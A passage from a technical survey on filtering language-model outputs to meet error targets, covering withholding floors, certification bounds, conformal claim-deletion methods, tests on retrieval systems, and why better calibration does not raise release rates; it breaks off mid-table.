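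*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same limit as a cap on the release rate, equal to the share of good outputs divided by 1 − α, and credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the question service, the cap is 21.1%. If the service has to answer at least 30% of questions, it cannot reach a 5% released error rate with these answers, even with a perfect score. Without a minimum answer rate, the limit does not rule out any target error rate, as long as some answers are good.

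A filter that controls the joint error rate can withhold a smaller share of answers, with a minimum of π − α, or 75% here. With a perfect score, it could then release 50 bad answers along with the 200 good ones, so 20% of the released answers would be bad.

When most outputs are bad, a more lenient target only slightly lowers the minimum share of outputs a filter must withhold. If 80% of outputs are bad, raising α from 5% to 20% lowers that minimum from 78.9% to 75%. Keeping α at 5% and reducing the bad rate by the same 15 points, to 65%, lowers it to 63.2%.

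### Graded losses

Some tasks have partial losses, such as the share of wrong statements in a report. Let μ be the average loss before filtering and M the largest loss that can occur. Withheld outputs then account for at most Mw of the average loss instead of w, and the floor becomes

w ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Suppose 40% of the statements in an average report are wrong and the target is 10%. If some reports are entirely wrong, M is 1 and the floor is 33.3%. If no report is more than 60% wrong, the floor rises to 60%, because withholding a report removes less error. If every report is exactly 40% wrong, the floor is 100%, because any selection of reports would still be 40% wrong.

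Kotte, who proves this version, estimates M from the largest loss in his data. A sample can miss the worst cases, which makes M too small and the floor too high, so setting M = 1 is safer. The choice made no difference in his study, because every dataset whose average loss exceeded the target included some complete failures, so his estimate of M was already 1.

### Withholding beyond the floor

Most filters have to withhold more than the floor. Kotte splits the smallest share that a filter can withhold with a given score into three parts:

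share withheld = floor + spread of losses + imperfect ordering.

The spread part is the share beyond the floor that the filter would have to withhold even if it could rank outputs by their actual losses. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the target is 25%. The average loss is 50%, so the floor is 33.3%. But withholding the worst third leaves losses between 0% and 66.7%, with an average of 33.3%. To reach 25%, the filter has to withhold the worst half, so the spread part is 16.7 percentage points. The floor is calculated as if each withheld output had the maximum loss, but most outputs in the worst half have less.

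With good-or-bad labels, the spread part is zero because every bad output has the maximum loss, so only imperfect ordering can push withholding above the floor. With the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, the question service has to withhold about 84.9% of its answers to reach a 5% released error rate, which is 6 points above the floor. This extra withholding reduces the number of good answers released from 200 to about 144. If the score were unrelated to quality, 80% of the released answers would be bad at every cut-off, and the filter would have to withhold everything. From the bad rate and the target alone, we can therefore conclude only that the share withheld must be between 78.9% and 100%.

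A score threshold makes the best use of the score only if expected loss falls as the score rises. Otherwise, the filter should rank outputs by their expected loss given the score. This follows from an older theory that assumes the data distribution is known. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best filter in that setting for three problems: one with a penalty for each rejection, one with a limit on the error rate, and one with a minimum release rate.

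A better score reduces ranking errors but cannot always remove the ordering part. If the available information doesn't distinguish bad outputs from good ones, no score can separate them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures a related gap, the accuracy that a filter loses relative to an ideal one at the same release rate. It attributes the gap to four sources: cases that are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier, limits of the model, ranking errors, and small samples. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds a fifth source, flaws in implementation and changes in the data. The sources are hard to measure separately because a larger model often improves both accuracy and ranking.

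### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte's study, a June 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, tests how often real scores can meet strict targets. He used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: four from the Qwen2.5 family, one Gemma 3 model and one Ministral model. Three of the eight datasets require marking names in text, two contain factual questions, two contain multiple-choice exam questions, and one requires extracting fields into a structured record. Two of the six scores use token probabilities, and the other four compare ten sampled outputs.

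Not every score suits every dataset, and the largest model had only two scores, which left 179 combinations. Kotte tested each at targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. He used 60% of each dataset for calibration and set δ at 10%.

The next table gives the average bad rate of the five smaller models on each dataset and the resulting floors. For marking names and extracting fields, the bad rate is an average loss.

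| Dataset | Task | Outputs | Bad rate | Floor at α = 10% | Floor at α = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoNLL | Names in news | 3,453 | 35.6% | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Few-NERD | Names in Wikipedia | 2,000 | 54.0% | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| WNUT | Names in social media | 1,287 | 48.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 1,000 | 44.1% | 37.9% | 30.1% |
| NQ Open | Factual questions | 3,610 | 80.4% | 78.2% | 75.5% |
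| MMLU-STEM | Exam questions | 400 | 51.6% | 46.2% | 39.5% |
| MMLU-Humanities | Exam questions | 400 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 16.6% |
| JSON-Extract | Field extraction | 600 | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

Kotte counted a configuration as certified if at least one cut-off passed the test. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80.

| Task | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
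| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking names | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exam questions | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Field extraction | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All tasks | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Field extraction accounts for 72 of the 80 successes with betting. Its average loss was already below every target, so many of these filters needed to withhold little. The examples also come from templates, which Kotte says may have made them easy. On the other tasks, betting certified 8 of 628 configurations, and no bound certified any at a target of 5% or 10%.

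The certified filters were reliable. When Kotte repeated the study with five random splits of the data, only one certified configuration exceeded its target on test data, and it did so in only one split. In the 51 cases that all three bounds certified, the filters withheld between 6.2% and 7.6% of outputs on average. But most of those cases were field extraction, so these figures provide almost no evidence about filters for high bad rates. Kotte's comparison with rule-of-thumb cut-offs, which withheld about 85% to 87% of outputs, is misleading because the rule-of-thumb average includes the hard tasks, while the certified average leaves out every configuration that failed.

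More combinations passed at higher targets. The best single bound certified 42 of the 179 combinations at a 30% target and 57 at 40%. At 30%, it certified 16% of the combinations for marking names, 8% for factual questions and 11% for exam questions. At 40%, it certified 28%, 13% and 19%. Kotte suggests that such targets could be useful for triage. But a 40% target is above the average bad rate on CoNLL and MMLU-Humanities, so a typical model would meet it there without a filter.

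### Too few released examples

No configuration on NQ Open passed, even at a 20% target. Kotte attributes this to the floor, but the floor would still allow a filter to release 24.5% of the answers. For an average model, about 425 of the roughly 2,170 calibration answers were good. At a 20% target, even Hoeffding's bound requires only 38 released answers without an error, so a score that perfectly separated good answers from bad ones would have passed easily. More likely, the actual scores did not separate them well enough, or the scans started at cut-offs with too few answers to pass. Exact-match grading may also have contributed.

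The MMLU-STEM calibration set was too small for Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound, which needs 150 released answers without an error to certify a 10% target. The set had 240 answers, and an average model got about 116 of them right. Even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have failed, although meeting the target requires withholding only 46.2% of answers. The exact binomial test needs 22 released answers without an error, so it could have certified a good enough score on the same data.

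The same can happen in the question service. If the operator grades 200 answers, about 40 are good. A perfect score releases those 40 without an error, but the p-value is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, which is too high for δ = 10%. The operator needs 45 good answers, or about 225 graded ones. If 99% of answers were bad, the operator would have to grade about 4,500 to find 45 good ones. With an imperfect score, the operator needs many more, because the test must allow for some errors.

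Very strict targets can cause the same problem even when few outputs are bad. Lee and colleagues filtered 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, of which 4.26% were wrong. For a target of 0.5%, the floor is 3.8%. They tested 23 filtering rules with δ = 5% and a Bonferroni correction, so a rule needs at least 1,224 released answers to pass, even if none are wrong. In ten of their fifteen splits, the calibration set was half the data, about 1,160 answers, so no rule could have passed. Their method certified a rule in five splits, probably the five with larger calibration sets.

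### Strict, uncertified and failed filters

A filter that withholds most outputs may be meeting its target, may have failed to find a certified cut-off, or may be missing its target. Kotte's original run, from before the recomputed results above, has an example of each.

| Model and dataset | Target | Withheld in test | Bad share of released | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 10% | 99% | 0% | Target met, almost nothing released |
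| Qwen2.5-14B, NQ Open | 20% | 100% | undefined | No cut-off certified |
| Ministral-8B, NQ Open | 20% | 91% | 37% | Target missed |

The Qwen2.5-7B filter released about four of 400 test answers, all of them correct. *CARE* (2026) reports less extreme cases for two filters on summaries of medical text, both fitted by conformal risk control with a 15% limit on the joint error rate. Across the datasets, one filter withheld 28% to 84% of summaries, including 6% to 73% of those with no unsupported statement. A bound on errors doesn't show how many good outputs a filter withholds. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) therefore combines its limit on errors with a guarantee on how often the system acts.

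Qwen2.5-14B had no certified cut-off on NQ Open, so the filter withheld everything. The error rate among released outputs is therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), not 0%. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) makes a similar point about a system that lets a compressed model handle a case if a threshold allows it and otherwise sends the case to the full model. If no threshold passes, the full model handles every case, which the paper says does not certify the compressed model as free of risk. The method in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which selects solutions with a formal proof checker, also rejects everything when no threshold passes. The target may still be reachable without a certified cut-off now, because the same cut-off might pass with more graded outputs.

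The Ministral filter withheld 91% of the answers, well above the floor of about 74% for that model, but 37% of the answers it released were bad. Withholding more than the floor is necessary for meeting the target but doesn't guarantee it. An earlier version of Kotte's software searched for cut-offs without stopping at the first failed test, which may explain the miss. Lee and colleagues also found that, at the 0.5% target, tests without a correction for multiple testing certified a rule in every split but exceeded the target on test answers. Corrected tests certified a rule in a third of the splits and never exceeded the target. Even a correctly fitted filter can miss its target, either by chance, with probability up to δ, or because the new outputs differ from the calibration set. When Kotte moved cut-offs between datasets, the filters exceeded their target in 14 of 16 tests, and differences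 between the datasets probably explain most of those misses.

### What a better generator changes

At a 5% target, each percentage-point drop in the bad rate lowers the floor by about 1.05 points. In Kotte's original run, the bad rate on TriviaQA was 55% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 27% for the 72-billion-parameter one, so the floor at a 10% target fell from 50.0% to 18.9%. On NQ Open, the larger model still had a bad rate of 70% and a floor of 66.7% at the same target. If the bad rate is below the target, the floor is zero. The largest model had an average loss of 24% on CoNLL, and Kotte could certify it at a 30% target without withholding anything.

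A lower bad rate also lets a filter with an imperfect score release more answers. Suppose a better model reduces the question service's bad rate from 80% to 50%, and the scores of good and bad answers keep the same distributions. At a 5% target, the filter can then use a lower cut-off and release about 47% of answers instead of 15%. Out of 1,000 answers, users receive about 447 good ones instead of 144. Calibration also takes less work, because a random sample contains more good answers and more of them clear the cut-off.

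A better model's errors may be harder to detect, however, which would raise the bad-output pass rate and cancel some of the gain. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a filter that had to meet two error limits. With an 8-billion-parameter model that answered 42% of questions correctly, the filter met both limits with a release rate of 75% by the paper's measure. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it met them with a release rate of 47%. Two alternative filters that set a cut-off on the model's confidence failed to meet the limits with the larger model, because that model's confidence was the least informative about its errors.

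## Removing false claims from long answers

A long answer can be mostly true and still count as bad, because one false claim is enough. If an answer contains k claims and each is false with probability e, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one false claim is

bad rate = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

If each answer contains ten claims, a claim error rate of 10% leaves 65% of answers with at least one false claim, and a rate of 30% leaves 97%. For 90% of ten-claim answers to be entirely right, the claim error rate would have to be about 1%.

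Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. If every answer has ten claims and 10% of all claims are false, the share of bad answers can range from 10%, when every claim in those answers is false, to 100%, when each answer has exactly one false claim.

A filter that releases or withholds whole answers also discards the true claims in bad ones. To reach a released error rate of 10%, it would have to withhold at least 61% of answers in the first example and 97% in the second. A filter that deletes individual claims would, with a perfect score, leave every answer correct by removing 10% of the claims in the first example and 30% in the second.

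### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, fit one cut-off for claims from a set of graded answers:

1. A language model answers n calibration questions and splits each answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a score and a label, true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim above it is true. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
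4. Sort these n thresholds and use the conformal quantile, the (n + 1)(1 − α)-th smallest (rounded up), as the cut-off.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above the cut-off, and have the model merge the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer has five claims that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. The answer's threshold in step 3 is 0.70, which keeps the two true claims that score above it but loses the true claim at 0.60. With 49 calibration answers and α = 20%, the cut-off is the 40th smallest of their thresholds.

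A new answer still contains a false claim after filtering only if its highest-scoring false claim is above the cut-off. If the answers are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most α, on average over calibration sets. Claims within an answer can depend on each other in any way, because each answer contributes only one number to the calibration. The target applies to whole answers rather than to individual claims, so α = 10% means that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claim.

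The guarantee covers the merged text only if merging neither adds nor removes a claim. A model that rewrites the fragments into smooth prose could do either. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version in which people grade the merged texts, which takes more work.

The tests used GPT-4, which often invented details in biographies. The best practical score counted how many of five further answers to the same question contained the claim. On FActScore, a set of requests for biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 30% to 80% and kept about half of the claims. The share rose from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics. These figures come from 50 hand-graded answers per dataset. With 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage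 points.

One mathematics problem asked for the sum of i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and so gave the wrong total. The filter removed both false steps and returned i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but leaves the user to finish the problem.

### Different thresholds and levels for different questions

A single cut-off can meet its target overall but miss it for some subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the cut-off depend on features of the question and answer. They fit it by quantile regression, with a penalty of 1 − α for each unit the cut-off is too low and α for each unit it is too high. At α = 10%, the penalty for being too low is nine times as large. With one cut-off for all answers, this gives the ordinary quantile. If the features mark which group a question belongs to, the failure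 probability is α within each group.

The researchers tested this method on 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a single cut-off, the failure rate varied with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. The new method met the target for both popular and obscure people by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. But the researchers counted a biography as a success if it had up to three false claims, because their scores were so weakly related to truth that a stricter standard would have left little text.

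Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary by question. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it but left a 37% chance of at least one unsupported claim. For each question, the system chooses a target that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and shows that probability to the user. In their tests on medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed success rates.

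Their third change was to learn a weighted combination of four claim scores that keeps as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of them written by language models. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with those references, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

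### Multiplying the claim scores

A fixed cut-off for each claim does not adjust for the number of claims in an answer. Suppose an answer has thirty claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. A cut-off of 0.95 would keep them all, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all thirty are true is only 55%.

MACI, a method from Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, sorts the claims from highest to lowest score and keeps the first k as long as

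p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ ≥ τ.

If the claims are independent and their probabilities are accurate, the product of those probabilities is the chance that every kept claim is true. With τ = 0.9, MACI would keep five of the thirty claims, since 0.98⁵ is 0.904 and 0.98⁶ is 0.886.

Real scores are not accurate probabilities, so MACI fits τ from graded answers. For each graded answer, it multiplies the claims' scores in ranked order until it reaches the first false claim. This product is the answer's lowest safe threshold, and τ is the conformal quantile of these products. A random rule at the boundary makes the filter slightly less strict. The highest-scoring false claim still determines where the multiplication stops, but the product also depends on how many claims rank above it and how high they score. MACI fits a separate τ for each group of questions, such as requests for medical information or for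 advice on what to do.

At a 90% target on medical questions, MACI kept 50% of the claims, Cherian and colleagues' method kept 31%, and Mohri and Hashimoto's kept 2%. On biographies, they kept 25%, 11% and 1%. All three methods had success rates of 89% or 90% on both datasets. Part of MACI's advantage comes from its scores, which combine the ratings of three large models. The share of claims kept rose when Noh and colleagues replaced one model's ratings with an average over several, and rose again when they replaced the average with a fitted weighting.

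They also object to using adjustable targets when the stakes are high. On the biographies, Cherian and colleagues' method with adjustable targets kept about as many claims as MACI (26% against 28%), but only 72% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 90% for MACI.

### Choosing whole answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting a step from a proof can make the rest useless. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) therefore choose among complete answers, scoring each by the product of its claims' scores. Their system samples 20 answers to a question, discards those that score below a fitted threshold, and picks one of the rest at random. The random pick always includes the option to abstain, which starts with a weight of 10% and becomes more likely as more answers are discarded.

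Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers in the tests. On mathematics problems with targets of 60% or more, claim deletion very often produced incomplete solutions. When the new system did not abstain, its solutions became more complete as the target rose. The biographies it wrote when it did not abstain also contained more claims than filtered ones, but were slightly less likely to be entirely true. The judge model rated a heavily cut biography higher than a statement that the system did not know the person, so claim deletion got the higher average rating for biographies when abstentions were included.

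### Tests on systems that retrieve documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents related to the question before it answers. The model may still make claims the documents do not support. Three studies in 2026 tested claim filters on RAG answers.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the models enough reference material to answer each question, so that retrieval errors would not affect the results. Filters with high targets still kept few true claims. The researchers also checked whether a filtered answer contained enough to answer the question, since a filter can remove the statement the user needs even if everything it keeps is true.

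They then tested the method when calibration and test data differed. When they fitted cut-offs on Mohri and Hashimoto's graded GPT-4 claims and applied them to claims from a small open model, the success rate could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones sharply reduced the success rate. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration answers brought the success rate back to the target, but left many more answers empty after filtering. More high-scoring false claims in the calibration set raise the cut-off, which also removes true claims with similar scores.

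Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write the next query. They scored a claim by how closely a retrieved passage resembled both the question and the claim. This is a weak test of truth, because a passage with the correct birth date also resembles a claim with a wrong one. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering raised this to 89% to 91% at a 90% target and 96% to 97% at a 95% target. The next table shows how much text was left.

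| Model | Questions | Non-empty answers, 90% target | Claims kept, 90% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 60.6% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 66.5% | 41.1% | 31.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 51.8% | 27.9% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
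| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 32.0% | 19.7% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 60.3% | 48.4% | 31.1% |

Some of the loss at the 95% target comes from using only 30 answers in each calibration set. With so few answers, the conformal quantile is the largest of the 30 thresholds, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set determines the cut-off. The effective target is therefore a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, rather than 95%. A larger calibration set would allow a somewhat lower cut-off.

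In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B as agents that decide whether to search again (*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*). They again used 60 questions per dataset, half of them for calibration. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna.

| Questions | Fully supported answers, no filter | Non-empty answers, 90% target | Claims kept, 90% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target |
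| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 36.5% | 23.6% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 51.2% | 43.2% |

The problem persisted with the newer model, GPT-6 Luna, whose filter at the 95% target left five out of six answers empty on Natural Questions. Without a filter, 64.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on that dataset were fully supported, almost the same share as GPT-6 Luna's. This does not show that the two models are equally accurate, because each model graded its own claims and GPT-6 Luna may be the stricter grader.

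In the unfiltered results, errors also cluster in the same answers. On Natural Questions, 23.6% of GPT-6 Luna's claims were unsupported, compared with 13.6% of Llama's, yet about 35% of answers from each model contained an unsupported claim. If every answer had ten claims and errors were independent, GPT-6 Luna's error rate would put an unsupported claim in 93% of answers.

### Counting empty answers as correct

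All of these methods count an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim, so a filter that deletes everything has a success rate of 100%. The guarantee sets a limit α on the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions that get an answer with a false claim. Among non-empty answers, the share with a false claim can be as high as α divided by the share of answers that are non-empty. If α is 10% and 32% of answers are non-empty, up to 31% of the non-empty answers can contain a false claim. The next table compares this limit with the rates that Rehman and Yeh measured.

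| System and questions | Target | Non-empty answers | Limit on non-empty answers with an unsupported claim | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 51.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 90% | 51.4% | 19.5% | 15.5% |
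| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 95% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 95% | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.4% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 90% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers, and the ones left were no more reliable. The overall success rate rose to 96.4% because more answers were empty, and empty answers count as successes. GPT-6 Luna's filter did improve the answers it released, since 34.7% of its unfiltered answers contained an unsupported claim.

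The measured rates probably make the filters look better than they were. Rehman and Yeh averaged the rates from 100 random splits of the data, so a split with one non-empty answer counted as much as a split with twenty. The September results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions appear to use the same kind of average. At the 90% target, 9.8% of all answers failed, just under the 10% limit, and 32.0% were non-empty, so 31% of the non-empty answers across all splits contained an unsupported claim, not the measured 26%. If GPT-6 Luna's filter at the 95% target failed on 1/31 of all questions, as the calibration rule predicts, its rate across all splits on Natural Questions would be about 19% instead of 10.9%.

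An operator who wants to limit errors among non-empty answers can count an answer as released if it keeps at least one claim, and choose the cut-off with Learn then Test. For a 10% target at δ = 10%, the binomial test needs 22 error-free non-empty answers. If 32% of answers are non-empty at that cut-off, finding those 22 takes at least 69 graded answers on average, more than twice as many as in Rehman and Yeh's calibration sets.

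## Whether better ranking repairs calibration

Better ranking can let a filter release more outputs. Noh and colleagues' claim filter, for example, kept more text at the same success rate when it combined the ratings of several models. But better ranking doesn't by itself make a score's probabilities accurate or a fitted cut-off valid.

### Changing the scale without changing the order

Suppose the question service replaces every score s with f(s), where f is a strictly increasing function, such as squaring for scores between 0 and 1. The order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

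A conformal filter for whole answers also makes the same decisions when refitted on the new scores. The quantile rule puts the cut-off at the k-th highest-scoring bad answer, which is the same answer on both scales. The scan in Learn then Test counts the same number of released answers and errors at each place in the ranking, so it stops at the same place. A new answer scores above the refitted cut-off exactly when it scored above the old one.

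A checker can rank answers perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose it scores each of 800 bad answers 0.98 and each of 200 good answers 0.99. Its AUROC is 1, and a fitted filter can release all the good answers and none of the bad ones. But the scores, read as probabilities, give each bad answer a 98% chance of being good, and the expected calibration error is about 0.78. An operator who trusted these probabilities and set the cut-off at 1 − α = 0.95 would release all 1,000 answers. Changing the scores to 0 for bad answers and 1 for good ones would make that fixed cut-off work, but the fitted filter would still release the same 200 answers.

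There are several exceptions:

- **Ties.** A correction that gives different scores the same value removes possible cut-offs. It can't undo existing ties either, which is why rescaling did nothing for the coarse scores in ConformalGuard, the phishing filter.
- **Fixed cut-offs.** A rule such as "release above 0.5" depends on the scale. So does a scan over a fixed list of values. Kotte tests 200 evenly spaced cut-offs between 0 and 1, and if a rescaling squeezed all scores into the range from 0.990 to 0.994, no cut-off on that list would separate them.
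- **Products of scores.** Noh and colleagues multiply the scores of an answer's claims, and the order of the products can change when the scale does.
- **Separate corrections for different groups.** Suppose 100 history answers and 100 medical answers all score 0.9, and 99 of the history answers but only 60 of the medical ones are good. A single cut-off releases both groups, with 20.5% errors, or neither. Correcting the scores to 0.99 and 0.60 lets the filter release the history answers alone, with 1% errors. The correction helps here because it changes the order.

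*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) tests how correcting probabilities affects a filter that chooses between two prediction models, a random forest of 1,500 decision trees and a single tree that people can read. A small classifier, the gate, scores how likely the single tree is to do about as well as the forest on each input. Sending an input to the single tree corresponds to releasing an output, and the input is bad if the tree's error exceeds the forest's by more than a set tolerance.

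They fitted three standard corrections on separate data, then refitted the cut-off. The table shows averages over 35 datasets, with a 20% target and a tolerance at which 26% of inputs are bad.

| Correction | Expected calibration error | Release rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the gate's original scaling | 0.184 | 44.6% |
| Beta calibration | 0.060 | 42.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 42.1% |
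| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 39.8% |

The calibration error fell by 61% to 74%, but the release rate fell slightly instead of rising. Beta calibration and temperature scaling changed the release rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points, while isotonic regression lowered it by 4.8 points. The paper's main text gives 2.5 points as the maximum change, which is incorrect for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives whole ranges of scores the same value, so some loss from ties is expected.

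The other two corrections should have changed nothing if they were strictly increasing, and at a stricter tolerance their release rates did match the original to three decimal places. Uddin and colleagues attribute the 2.5-point drop to the corrections lowering overconfident scores on borderline inputs, but a refitted cut-off would have moved down with those scores. The drop more likely came from a few datasets where the gate's ranking was barely better than chance and the fitted correction flattened or reversed it. One dataset going from 88% released to nothing would lower an average over 35 datasets by 2.5 points.

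### Threshold validity with a better score

The guarantee for a fitted cut-off comes from the fitting rule and the assumptions about the data, so a good score cannot provide one if the rule doesn't. A good score can make an unsafe cut-off less likely in practice, because more cut-offs are safe when good and bad outputs have scores that are far apart.

A stronger prediction model can even make misses more frequent. Uddin and colleagues compared their gate with a method that predicts how much worse the single tree will do, adds a conformal safety margin to get an upper limit, and releases the input if that limit is within the tolerance. A released input can be bad only if its true value is above the upper limit, which happens for at most a share α of all inputs on average. The method therefore limits the joint error rate, but Uddin and colleagues wanted to limit the released error rate.

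With a linear prediction model, this method released something in 102 combinations of dataset and tolerance, and the released error rate exceeded the 20% target in 56% of them. With a more flexible model, it released something in 177 combinations and exceeded the target in 72%. The method released more inputs with the flexible model, but its guarantee still covered a different error rate from the one measured among released inputs.

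The gate's guarantee also has a gap. Unlike the scan in Learn then Test, the search for the gate's cut-off starts at the most lenient candidate and continues past failed tests until one passes, so unsafe cut-offs have many chances to pass by luck. At a 10% target with δ = 10%, the gate exceeded the target in 7 of the 34 combinations where it released anything. This doesn't prove a violation, because combinations with no releases also count towards the guarantee and the test sets were small. But however good the gate is, proving the guarantee would require a different search or a correction for multiple tests.

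### The pass-rate ratio a ranking must reach

Filtering multiplies the odds of bad to good outputs by b/g, where b and g are the shares of bad and good outputs that pass. To bring the odds from π/(1 − π) down to α/(1 − α) or less, a filter needs

g / b ≥ π(1 − α) / ((1 − π)α).

For the question service at a 5% target, a good answer must be at least 76 times as likely to pass as a bad one. The next table gives the required ratio for other bad rates and targets.

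| Bad rate | α = 20% | α = 10% | α = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 80% | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 95% | 76 | 171 | 361 |
| 99% | 396 | 891 | 1,881 |

The question service's original cut-off has a ratio of 18. At a bad rate of 80%, that is enough for a 20% target but far too low for a 5% target.

Since g cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 76 also requires b to be at most 1/76, or 1.3%. AUROC is the average of g over all values of b from 0% to 100%, and almost 99% of that range corresponds to cut-offs that are too lenient for the question service. A score can therefore gain a lot of AUROC by sorting mediocre answers from terrible ones, even though the filter will withhold both.

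Uddin and colleagues varied the bad rate by changing the tolerance. The table lists their results at a 20% target alongside the ratio that each average bad rate requires.

| Bad inputs | Required ratio | Median AUROC | Release rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87% | 26.8 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 84% | 21.0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 57% | 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.3% |
| 34% | 2.1 | 0.57 | 24.3% |
| 26% | 1.4 | 0.58 | 44.6% |
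| 18% | 0.9 | 0.59 | 66.1% |

The gate released nothing at the tolerance where it ranked inputs best. At that tolerance, 84% of inputs were bad, and no cut-off reached the required ratio of 21. If the scores of good and bad inputs had followed bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.70, the ratio would have reached 21 only at a cut-off that passes about 0.02% of the good inputs. Each calibration set had about 300 inputs, of which about 48 were good, so the gate would have had nothing to release.

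The paper concludes that the release rate depends mainly on ranking quality. Its evidence is that the gate released 44.6% of inputs when 74% were good, and that correcting the probabilities did not close this gap. That rules out miscalibration as the main cause, but the paper did not test a gate with better ranking. Across the six tolerances, the bad rate had a much larger effect than the differences in AUROC.

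### Two scores with the same AUROC

Two checkers for the question service could both have an AUROC of 0.80. One, the clean-top checker, ranks 120 of the 200 good answers above everything else and mixes the other 80 randomly with the 800 bad ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80, because 60% of the good answers rank above every bad one and the rest rank above a randomly chosen bad one half the time.

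The mixed-top checker is good at recognising terrible answers. It puts 480 of the 800 bad answers at the bottom and shuffles the other 320 with all the good ones. A good answer always outranks the bottom 60% of bad answers and outranks the rest half the time, so the AUROC is the same as the other checker's. The table compares the two checkers and adds a mixed-top checker with much better ranking. The counts are averages over many batches.

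| Checker | Order of the answers, from the top | AUROC | Lowest possible released error rate | Good answers released at a 5% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
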